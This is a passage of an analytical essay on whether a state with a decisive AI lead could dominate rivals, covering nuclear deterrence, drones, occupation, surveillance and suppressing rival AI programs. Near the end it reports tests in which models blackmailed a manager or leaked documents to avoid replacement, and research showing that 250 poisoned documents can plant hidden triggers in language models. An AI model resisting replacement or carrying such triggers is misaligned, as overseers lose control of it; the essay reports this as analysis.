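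He expected systems that could complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, and the necessary AI in the mid-2030s. By late 2026 the best models could already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the necessary AI may arrive sooner than he expected. Pimpale estimates that building the satellites and interceptors would still take two to five years after a country has a large enough lead.

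A leader that built its defences in secret would leave the rival less time to respond, but it would get nothing from its advantage without starting a nuclear war. If it built them openly, the rival might give in without a fight, or it might use the years of construction to make its own weapons harder to destroy.

### What the weaker side could do

The weaker side could build more weapons, keep more submarines at sea and hide its missile trucks better. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI would make hiding easier. Herbert Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that more sensors do not necessarily give an attacker a clearer picture. Some of the data may be false, so the attacker needs a theory of which to ignore. The computing power needed to combine the data can also grow faster than the supply of computers.

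Lin notes that this computing problem applies to the worst cases, and that many real situations may be easier. A nearly correct answer may also be enough for a general deciding where to send tanks, but it would be less useful to an attacker who had to find every warhead.

Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception (Karadeniz, 2025). An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment, and suggests that underwater drones could imitate nuclear submarines. A country with 100 missile trucks and 900 convincing decoys would force an attacker to hit 1,000 vehicles at once.

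The defender can also test its methods more easily than the attacker, which cannot rehearse the real strike. The defender can use its own sensors to search for its submarines, and keep changing its tactics until the sensors cannot find them. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese weapon. That doubt would probably shrink if the same system had been right about everything else for years.

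A frightened government could take more dangerous steps. Goldstein and Salib suggest it might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps resetting it. It could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defence could not stop such an explosion, which might cause a nuclear winter. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their weapons would survive a first strike.

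These measures would also endanger the leader, because an accidental launch could kill its citizens even if it never planned to attack. Pimpale thinks the leader would have no incentive to sign a treaty that helped only its rival, but a hair-trigger alert would create one, because limits on satellites and interceptors might persuade the rival to take its weapons off alert. The rival could also try to sabotage the leader's AI program before the gap became too wide, but that could start a war.

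### What drones and robots have replaced in Ukraine

Most countries could resist only with conventional forces. The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of how far machines can replace soldiers. Drones now do much of the scouting and much of the killing that artillery used to do. Ukrainian officials estimated in 2025 that drones caused at least 70% of the casualties. Ground robots carry ammunition to the front and bring back the wounded over roads too dangerous for drivers.

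Robots have also occasionally replaced infantry. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. In early 2026 Ukrainian soldiers described a robot with a machine gun that had covered one position for 45 days, though people had to reload and service it regularly.

But these were small actions in a war still fought by large numbers of people. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine's forces had 880,000 members, and President Putin said that September that more than 700,000 Russians were at the front. Russian troops entered the city of Pokrovsk that autumn mainly in small groups on foot. Most drones also need a human operator and a working radio, cable or satellite link. A Starlink failure in July 2025 interrupted Ukrainian military communications along the whole front for about two and a half hours.

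The war therefore shows that machines can make it very dangerous for an army to move, but it has not yet shown that they can take over a country. It also shows how quickly the weaker side can adopt the same weapons. Ukraine and Russia have remained fairly evenly matched in drones, so the war is a poor guide to what would happen if one side's machines were years ahead.

The United States is now reorganising its forces around such weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was that armed forces need a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars".

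Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo on creating the command. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to start operating by 1 October. The command needs legislation from Congress. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the same comparison that Pimpale uses. Under the memo, the armed services must also create careers in robotics, so for now the Pentagon is planning for people to work with these machines, not for an army without people.

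### Whether automated forces still need foreign bases

Small drones cannot cross an ocean, so an automated force still has to get close to its target. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States relied heavily on foreign territory to do this. OSW's *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe* (2026) reports that about 85 American refuelling aircraft were in Europe and the Azores, with about 65 more in the Middle East. About a fifth of the American forces sent to the Middle East came from Europe.

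Britain at first refused to let the United States use British bases for the war with Iran. A year earlier, American bombers had gone to Diego Garcia, a British island base in the Indian Ocean, before attacking the Houthis in Yemen, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*. On 1 March 2026 Britain agreed to let the United States use its bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles at their source. OSW says Britain changed its policy after Iran struck a British base in Cyprus. The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* reports that on 20 March Britain extended the permission to strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone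 could keep defensive and offensive missions apart in a real war.

Spain refused to let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón or fly through Spanish airspace for the war. President Trump threatened to cut off all trade and said that American forces could "just fly in and use" the base, according to OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026). Spain still refused at the end of March. The United States put bombers in England rather than use the Spanish base without permission, which added many hours to each flight, The Aviationist (2026) reports. Portugal kept its Azores airfield open to American aircraft in transit.

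Spain's refusal made the war more expensive but did not stop it. According to SOFX, a White House official said the United States did not need help from "Spain or anyone else", although Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that the alliance was supposed to provide bases. Spain withheld active help but otherwise acquiesced. Its air traffic controllers kept guiding American bombers through international airspace, and B-2 bombers from Missouri flew through the Strait of Gibraltar, as international law allows.

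In June 2025, B-2s flew from Missouri to bomb Iran and back in about 37 hours, which suggests how a leader might manage without foreign bases. A bomber that needs 37 hours for a mission can fly only about a third as many missions as one that needs 12, so the leader would need about three times as many aircraft. That is a serious obstacle when each bomber costs billions of dollars, but automated factories could make it a minor one. They could also replace munitions faster, which matters because OSW estimates that the Iran war used up more than a year's production of several missile types within days.

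The leader would need ports and airfields more if its robots had to occupy ground, because the robots would need fuel, spare parts and somewhere to recharge nearby. It could capture a port from its enemy or supply the robots from ships, but both would be easier with a friendly neighbour.

Automated forces also need data. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans, and each has to come ashore in some country. When several cables broke in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft warned of delays in traffic through the Middle East. A country that hosted a landing station could shut it down or intercept its traffic. The leader could use satellites instead, at lower capacity, or give its drones enough computing power to make most decisions themselves, but then it would have to trust weapons it could no longer easily recall.

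### Defeating a state and making it comply

The Iran war also shows how a much weaker country can refuse without nuclear weapons. *The Iran War* (Schmitt, 2026) argues that the United States won nearly every engagement but was losing the war. Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) reports that in early November commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below its prewar level. Although American warships were blockading Iran's ports, Iran was still setting conditions for Washington to meet before the strait could reopen. Diesel in the United States cost about 65% more than a year earlier.

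Analysts disagree about whether Iran came out ahead. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, wrote in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* replies that Iran is weaker and still losing the longer contest, though it calls a final American victory unattainable. Both views are consistent with Iran having lost a great deal and still refusing to do as it is told.

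*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sets out the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, and compellence, which aims to change what they are already doing. It adds that a threat works only if the other side believes it will escape punishment by complying. Better weapons make the punishment worse, but they do not make it more believable that complying will prevent it. A government that expects the leading state to remove it anyway has little reason to give in.

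AI could reduce the leader's need for the enemy's cooperation in a war like this. Cheap interceptors and automated minesweepers might reopen the strait without Iran's agreement. If the leader's economy did not need Gulf oil, it could ignore the closure, although its allies might not be able to. But some demands, such as handing over hidden nuclear material, require the other government to act. If that government refused, the leader could send in machines to search the whole country, but it would have to control about 90 million people during the search.

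## Whether machines could govern a foreign population without its cooperation

To control 90 million people during such a search, an occupier would have to govern them, which would include keeping the water running, catching thieves and noticing who was planning an ambush. In past occupations, local people did most of this work, and the occupier usually wanted taxes, coal or labour from them as well. AI could make it much easier to stop people from rebelling without making them any more willing to work.

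### Whether conquest pays

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can suppress resistance in a modern country and take a great deal from it. Many scholars had assumed that strikes, sabotage and fighting would make the occupier spend more than it took. Liberman studied five cases: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland under France and Belgium in 1923–24, Japan's East Asian empire, Western Europe under the Nazis, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Where occupation brought in little, as in Belgium, he blamed a lack of ruthlessness. Alex Danchev's critical review in Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), reports Liberman's estimate that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

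Liberman counted only what an occupier gained and spent inside the occupied country. He left out the cost of the invasion and of fighting states that came to the victim's aid, and he accepted that these costs usually make conquest a mistake. Danchev finds the result misleading without these costs, since Hitler lost to a coalition stronger than Germany and everything it had seized. But a state with a decisive AI advantage would not face a stronger coalition, so Liberman's calculation would leave out much less.

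Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman's cases are biased because he could only study countries that an invader had conquered firmly enough to exploit. A country that gives in quickly, as France did in 1940, may also be easier to hold. Brooks suspects that the Nazis would have had far more trouble in Britain. A state that could defeat anyone would also end up with populations that are harder to control.

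Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one from after 1945. He cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of national output in 1980, nearly two thirds of it on Eastern Europe. Soviet forces had to intervene there on a large scale only three times, which Liberman took to mean that control was cheap. Brooks replies that East Europeans may have stayed quiet because Soviet troops were already there and Moscow was subsidising their economies.

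### How a few thousand Germans ran France

The German occupation of France is better evidence for Liberman. The Banque de France opened an account for the German authorities. The French government at first had to pay 400 million francs a day into it, and Germany could spend the money on French goods. White reports in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that the payments rose from 19.5% of French output in 1940 to 55.5% in 1943. They totaled 111% of France's 1939 output, not counting what the Germans looted. Official food rations fell from 2,500 calories a day to 1,200 at their lowest.

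According to Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of its war costs.

Germany needed very few people in France to collect all this. *From the Ashes* (Menard 2005) cites the historian Tony Judt's figures of 1,500 German administrators and 6,000 German police in a country of about 40 million, or one for every 5,300 inhabitants. These figures exclude the army, much of which was there to defend the coast. Germany had too few staff to govern Western Europe directly, so it supervised local authorities and left daily business to them (EHRI, *General Introduction Part II*). French officials raised the taxes and sold the bonds that paid for much of the occupation, and French police helped to round up Jews.

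White thinks most French officials and citizens cooperated because they believed Germany had won and would dominate Europe. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that domestic political rivalries and the international situation also kept French nationalism from producing wholesale resistance. A state with a secure lead in AI might benefit from the same resignation. French attitudes changed as Germany began to lose the war and drafted French workers for its factories, but a population that saw no chance of the AI-leading state losing would have less reason to change its mind.

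The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that economists concluded the French payments were probably the most an occupier can extract while leaving a state intact. Those payments depended on the French state. An occupier that wanted as much without the state's help would have to replace the tax offices, banks and railways or find a way to make them run under guard.

### Factories without willing engineers

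Brooks accepts that a ruthless occupier might crush resistance, but he argues that an advanced economy would still yield less than an older industrial one. Many machines lose much of their value without the workers who know how to use them. A guard can see whether a miner is digging but cannot easily tell whether an engineer is thinking or stalling. Investors have little reason to fund new products in a country whose ruler can seize the profits, and the close supervision that occupiers rely on tends to discourage invention.

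Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that could once have captured a whole car industry might now capture only the factory that makes the transmissions. It would have to make or buy the other parts, and foreign companies would gradually find safer suppliers. The chip industry is an extreme example. An army that seized ASML's assembly halls would still need the company's foreign suppliers and engineers willing to fix problems.

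AI would weaken several of these arguments. A state that could defeat every country at once could take the Dutch and German factories together, and no country would be left to impose sanctions. AI could check engineers' work closely enough to catch most stalling. If it could also do the engineers' jobs, their refusal would no longer matter. But AI that capable could probably also help the state build its own chipmaking machines, which would remove much of the reason to conquer ASML. Conquering a country for its skilled production would be most tempting before AI reached that point, while a few thousand engineers could still make the conquest fail.

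### Why occupations have needed so many people

Occupiers often want security more than profit. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) examines 24 occupations since 1815 in which the occupier meant to leave eventually, so it excludes Nazi rule in France and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. Edelstein judged seven to be successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. Six of the successes, including Germany and Japan, came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Only one of the seven occupations that aimed just to stop a country from becoming a threat succeeded, a lower rate than for those that also tried to rebuild its politics and economy.

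Edelstein found that occupations were more likely to succeed when the occupied population thought it needed the occupier's help, when both sides feared the same enemy, and when the occupier made a believable promise to leave. A state with a decisive AI advantage could offer substantial help with rebuilding. But if it had disarmed every dangerous country, it would have no common enemy to protect the population from, and if it meant to rule permanently, it could not believably promise to leave. However, Edelstein counted an occupation as a success only if its results justified its cost. If machines had lowered that cost enough, some of the occupations he counted as failures would have been successes.

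The RAND analyst James Quinlivan estimated in 1995 that difficult operations, such as those in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, including local forces. At that ratio, Iraq, which had about 25 million people in 2003, would have needed a force of about 500,000. Eric Shinseki, the American army's chief of staff, told Congress that year that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops, and a senior Pentagon official called his estimate "wildly off the mark".

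| Country | Foreign personnel | Population | Personnel per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940–44, German officials and police only | 7,500 | 40 million | 0.2 |
| Japan, 1945 | 450,000 | 72 million | 6 |
| Iraq, 2007, American troops only | 170,000 | 28 million | 6 |
| Iran, if an occupier followed Quinlivan's rule alone | 1.8 million | 90 million | 20 |

Japan and Iraq had about the same ratio of American troops to inhabitants, but Japan's own government was still working and few Japanese resisted. In Iraq the Americans dissolved the army in May 2003, which put several hundred thousand armed and trained men out of work, and barred many members of the ruling party from public jobs. Violence fell sharply in 2007 and 2008. More American troops had arrived, but the United States was also paying about 100,000 Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighbourhoods.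 These guards could tell who did not belong there, and foreign soldiers usually could not.

The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Iraq war had cost $815 billion by 2014. In 2021 the US government's inspector general for Afghanistan reported that the US had spent $837 billion on fighting there and another $145 billion on reconstruction. More than $80 billion of American money had gone to the Afghan army and police, but they collapsed within weeks as the Americans withdrew. They had strong reasons to stop fighting for a side that was about to lose. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) models an occupier as an employer that depends on a local elite, and explains the failure of some occupations partly by what that elite loses by complying.

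Machines could do much of this work. Drones and cameras could watch roads, robots could guard buildings, and losing them would not turn voters at home against the war. AI can already translate and summarise documents in most major languages, which would have helped the American officers who could not read Japanese ministries' documents. It could also assess taxes and answer complaints. Finding out who planted a bomb would be harder, because occupiers have often learned this from neighbours who chose to tell them.

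### What surveillance has achieved

In 1990 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that advanced economies were becoming harder to police because they depended on computers, photocopiers and free access to information, all of which also help rebels. Liberman replied that barcodes, miniature microphones, video cameras and databanks were more useful to a police state than to its opponents. Liberman had little evidence for this at the time, but China has since provided some.

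*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, tests whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. The economists combined almost three million Chinese government contracts with news records of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To measure its effect, they relied on the fact that people are more likely to protest in good weather. Where authorities had already bought more of the technology, the same weather led to less unrest. This is good evidence that surveillance can reduce unrest, although it does not show whether people were any less angry. But the Chinese government was policing its own country, where it already had a large police force and a Party branch in almost every neighbourhood.

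Xinjiang, where China has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims, is closer to an occupation, and surveillance there required many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in roughly the year after a new Party secretary took over in August 2016. The region's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes, where they asked about religion and politics.

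Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The authorities were willing to lock up people who had done nothing, so the system did not have to be accurate. AI can now question suspects and read a whole village's messages, which it could not do in 2017, so a similar campaign today would probably need fewer officials.

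Xinjiang's security budget in 2017 was about $350 per resident. The United States spent around $90 billion a year on the war in Iraq, or more than $3,000 per Iraqi. The comparison is very rough, because China paid much lower wages and was not fighting a war. Still, it suggests that watching a population that cannot fight back costs far less than fighting an insurgency, and better surveillance might help an occupier prevent one.

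Israel's experience with Palestinians shows that close surveillance can fail to prevent an attack. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's servers. Israel was already watching Gaza closely before October 2023, but that month Hamas used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns along the fence and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan of the attack more than a year earlier and decided that Hamas could not carry it out. Better AI might have rated the plan as more credible, but someone would still have had to believe its warning.

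In the West Bank, surveillance has not replaced soldiers or local police. Palestinian security forces still police the main cities, often in coordination with Israel. In early 2025 Israel sent troops into several refugee camps in the north, and about 40,000 people had to leave their homes.

### Detecting dissent, preventing it and getting people to work

Even very accurate surveillance produces many false alarms when few people are dangerous. Suppose 9,000 of a country's 90 million people are planning attacks, and a system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 8,900 attackers and 900,000 innocent people. An occupier could detain them all, as China might, but detention would anger their families and the occupier would lose their labor. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about 9,000 innocent people would be flagged, or half the list.

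A government that knows about dissent cannot always stop it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants for 16 million people. They knew a large protest would take place in Leipzig on 9 October, but some 70,000 people marched, the security forces did not fire, and the government fell within weeks. This fits Arendt's view that a ruler's weapons are useless once the people holding them stop obeying. Robots might have fired on the marchers, and they could have blocked the roads or arrested the organisers the night before. Machines that never refuse orders would therefore make detecting dissent much more useful to a ruler.

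Machines would do less to make people work well. An occupier can threaten workers with hunger, and Liberman thought this would work better in modern societies because so few people grow their own food. That threat may be enough to get coal out of a mine, but it is a poor way to get new ideas, and people forced to work can hide what they produce. Scherner and White cite an estimate that Dutch farmers kept 20–25% of their output from the authorities during the German occupation. AI could probably find much of a hidden harvest using satellite pictures and delivery records, but it would have more trouble finding an idea that an engineer kept to herself.

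Loyalty is even harder to judge, because people who know they are being watched will pretend to be loyal. Their ruler may then mistake fear for support. An occupier that wanted only acquiescence could accept this as long as its machines could handle an unexpected revolt.

### When the leader needs nothing from the people

A leading state with automated factories might not need the population's work. It would then lose nothing if people refused to work, and would have to worry only about resistance. It might not even need to govern. If robots ran a mine like Shinkolobwe, where American officials had worried about unrest among the workers, the state could fence off and defend a few square miles and ignore the rest of the country.

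The leading state could also pay people not to resist. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 90 million people would cost $90 billion, about what the United States spent each year in Iraq. That is around 0.3% of American output today and would be 0.03% if the economy grew tenfold. People who depended on the money would have a reason not to rebel, because the state could stop paying them.

But people whose work is worth nothing to a ruler also lose some protection. In Western Europe the Nazis wanted industrial production, so they left most officials in place. In Eastern Europe, where they wanted land and planned to destroy or expel much of the population, they relied on terror from the start. Resistance there was much greater, and Germany used large forces to fight partisans. A leader whose machines could suppress such resistance with little effort would have less practical reason to avoid terror.

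Expulsion has also taken a lot of manpower. In 1838 the United States wanted the Cherokees' land but not their labour, and it sent about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to remove some 16,000 people. Thousands of Cherokees died. A state with robots would not need to find thousands of people willing to do such work.

The leader would probably still want to know what was happening in the places it otherwise ignored. If cheap new weapons could threaten it from anywhere, fencing off a mine would not be enough, and it would have to search homes and laboratories across the country. Automated surveillance would reduce the number of people needed for this, but the leader would then depend much more on the surveillance systems.

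### Who controls the machines

Replacing local police with AI would make an occupier dependent on the companies that supply it. In September 2025, after the report about the phone recordings, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to the Israeli unit. The unit could look for another supplier, and a government can order its own companies to cooperate or take them over. But the government would still need the engineers who understood the systems. A few hundred engineers could disrupt the whole occupation, whereas each of the thousands of officials who served La Boétie's tyrant could disrupt only a small part of his rule. However, a ruler would also find it easier to watch and reward so few people.

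The ruler would also need the machines to obey. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, 16 leading models from several companies worked in simulated offices. Some blackmailed a manager or leaked documents to avoid being replaced or to pursue a goal. Explicitly forbidding this made it less common but did not stop it. The situations were artificial and the models were older, but an automated police force might run millions of copies of the same model. A fault that rarely appeared in testing could then affect a whole country at once, which is less likely with human officers because they seldom all change their minds together.

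The occupied population might even be able to cause such a fault. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and the largest model was small by current standards. But if an occupier trained its models on people's messages, those people would be writing part of the training data.

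If the occupier found a fault in the system, it might have to switch it off. The American order of June 2026, which followed a dispute over a flaw in Anthropic's newest models, left most users without them for more than two weeks. For most of them this was an inconvenience. If the same models had been policing a country of 90 million people, the occupier would have had to leave a flawed system in charge or do without police until it was fixed. It could keep human troops in reserve, but under Quinlivan's rule it would need 1.8 million of them.

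## Suppressing rival AI programs for good, or securing their consent

An occupier that policed a country with AI would struggle to keep control if the population had equally good AI. A leader that relied on AI to outgrow other countries or find their submarines would have the same problem, so it would have to stop rivals from catching up. It could suppress their AI programs by withholding chips, preventing copying, or sabotaging and bombing data centres, or it could offer rivals something in return for halting them. Suppression does not require their consent, but the leader may have to keep it up for as long as anyone abroad wants to build advanced AI.

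### How far behind China is

American companies have developed every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models. But Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimated that China was still six to eight months behind.

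Other measures of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at only 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reports.

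A percentage gap depends heavily on the test, since two models that both answer nearly everything correctly will look alike even if one is much more capable. The lag in months is more useful because the leader can use it to estimate how much time it has. However, it covers only released models. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in spring 2026, so the American lead may be longer than the measured lag.

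### Withholding chips

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and its allies have withheld chipmaking machines. Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

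On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting sales of AI chips abroad, aimed mainly at third-party data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must identify their end users, and chip sellers need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

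Such a rule works only if someone in Malaysia or Indonesia checks who is renting the chips. A leader that wants to suppress one rival may therefore need active help from many other countries. Chips that report their own location would reduce this need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests them as a way to keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

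The controls also cost American companies sales, and the government has not applied them consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

Still, the controls have kept Chinese companies short of computing power. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire says American firms make almost all the specialised chips that can run it. He thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology. However, China's lag in mid-2026 was about the same as its average since 2023. The controls may have kept China from catching up, but a seven-month lead would be a weak basis for permanent dominance unless AI progress became much faster.

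### Copying American models

Chinese developers also keep up by distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation lets developers skip some of the most expensive work, though it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the weaker model still needs computing power.

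According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic complained about Chinese distillation early in 2026, and the White House issued a warning in April. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese labs.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3. Fable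 5 was at most a few months old when K3 came out, so copying can evidently be very quick.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. If the official is right, the United States could slow China considerably by keeping its best models to itself, although its companies would lose customers and its allies would lose access. Withholding the models would achieve less if most of the progress came from Chinese engineers' own work.

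The agencies recommend milder measures. They want American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The altered answers might also mislead some innocent customers. McGuire thinks the United States probably can't stop distillation completely. He would rather make it less useful by denying China the computing power for the parts of training that it can't copy.

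### Sabotage and strikes

A leader could also damage a rival's program directly. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them within months. AI training might be easier to disrupt unnoticed, since a small error in the data or software could waste a very expensive run. But a developer that expected such attacks could check its work and keep copies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had much impact, even in wars between countries skilled at them.

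Bombing would more reliably destroy a data centre, but the researchers and copies of the models might well survive. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret program, much of which foreign intelligence agencies missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Attacking China would also risk nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

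A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would have less to fear. Amadori and colleagues write that it could make its dominance permanent by using or threatening force to stop every other AI program. To do this, the leader would still have to find those programs.

### Why there would be more to watch each year

Rival programs are likely to become harder to find because developers keep learning to get the same results from less computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today.

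| Time for the required computing power to halve | Chips needed after 2 years | Chips needed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 30,500 | 9,300 |
| 8 months | 12,500 | 1,600 |
| 5 months | 3,600 | 130 |

If chip speed also doubled every two years, the 1,600 in the middle row would fall to about 400. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to spot by satellite, but 400 chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

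Suppose the world has ten data centres with at least 100,000 chips, and each tenfold drop in size brings ten times as many sites. At the eight-month rate, a leader that watches ten sites today would have to watch 640 four years from now, or about 2,600 if chips also became faster.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the gains appear only in large-scale training and that progress for small models has been much slower. A small hidden program might therefore be less capable than the table suggests. But AI that does its own research might find savings faster than human researchers did.

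How much this matters depends on what the leader is trying to prevent. If it only wants to stay ahead, it can use the same efficiency gains in its own much larger data centres, and a rival with 400 chips may not be a serious threat. If it wants to keep everyone below a fixed level, perhaps because AI above that level could design a terrible weapon, it has to watch more places every year. It also cannot recall models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

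### What each approach would cost

Suppose suppression costs s in its first year and the cost then grows at a rate of g a year. The leader discounts future costs at a rate of r a year. In today's terms, suppressing rivals for ever costs:

Suppression costs s / (r − g)

The formula works only if g is below r. Otherwise the discounted cost never shrinks from one year to the next, and the total has no limit.

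With consent, the leader makes a single concession worth K and then pays v each year to verify that its rival is keeping the agreement:

Consent costs K + v / r

If s is 1, r is 5%, g is 3%, K is 10 and v is 0.3, suppression costs 50 and consent costs 16. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a steadily growing burden can justify a large concession. Verification might also become harder as computing needs fall. If v also grew by 3% a year, consent would cost 25, still half as much as suppression.

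AI could reverse the result by reading satellite images, tracking chips and detecting unusual electricity use, all of which would lower s. It could also raise g by helping rivals train models with less computing power.

| First-year cost of suppression | Growth per year | Total cost of suppression | Cheaper approach, if consent costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50 | Consent |
| 0.3 | 3% | 15 | Suppression |
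| 0.2 | 4% | 20 | Consent |
| Any amount | 5% or more | No limit | Consent |

A growth rate of 3% may be far too low. At the eight-month rate, the number of sites in the earlier example would multiply by about 2.8 each year. The cost of watching each site would have to fall by about 63% a year to keep the total cost from growing by more than 5%. Automated surveillance might manage this for a few years, but probably not indefinitely.

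A leader might not need to suppress its rivals indefinitely, though. With the original numbers, ten years of suppression would cost 8.7 and ten years of consent 12.3. Suppression would cost less than consent for up to about 16 years. A government that expected to become unassailable within a few years might therefore choose suppression even if it could never sustain it permanently.

The rival might also cheat. In the original example, consent leaves the leader 34 better off. If successful cheating would leave the leader 340 worse off, consent would still be better as long as the chance of successful cheating was less than 10 percentage points higher than the chance that a rival would escape suppression.

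### How suppression worked in Iraq

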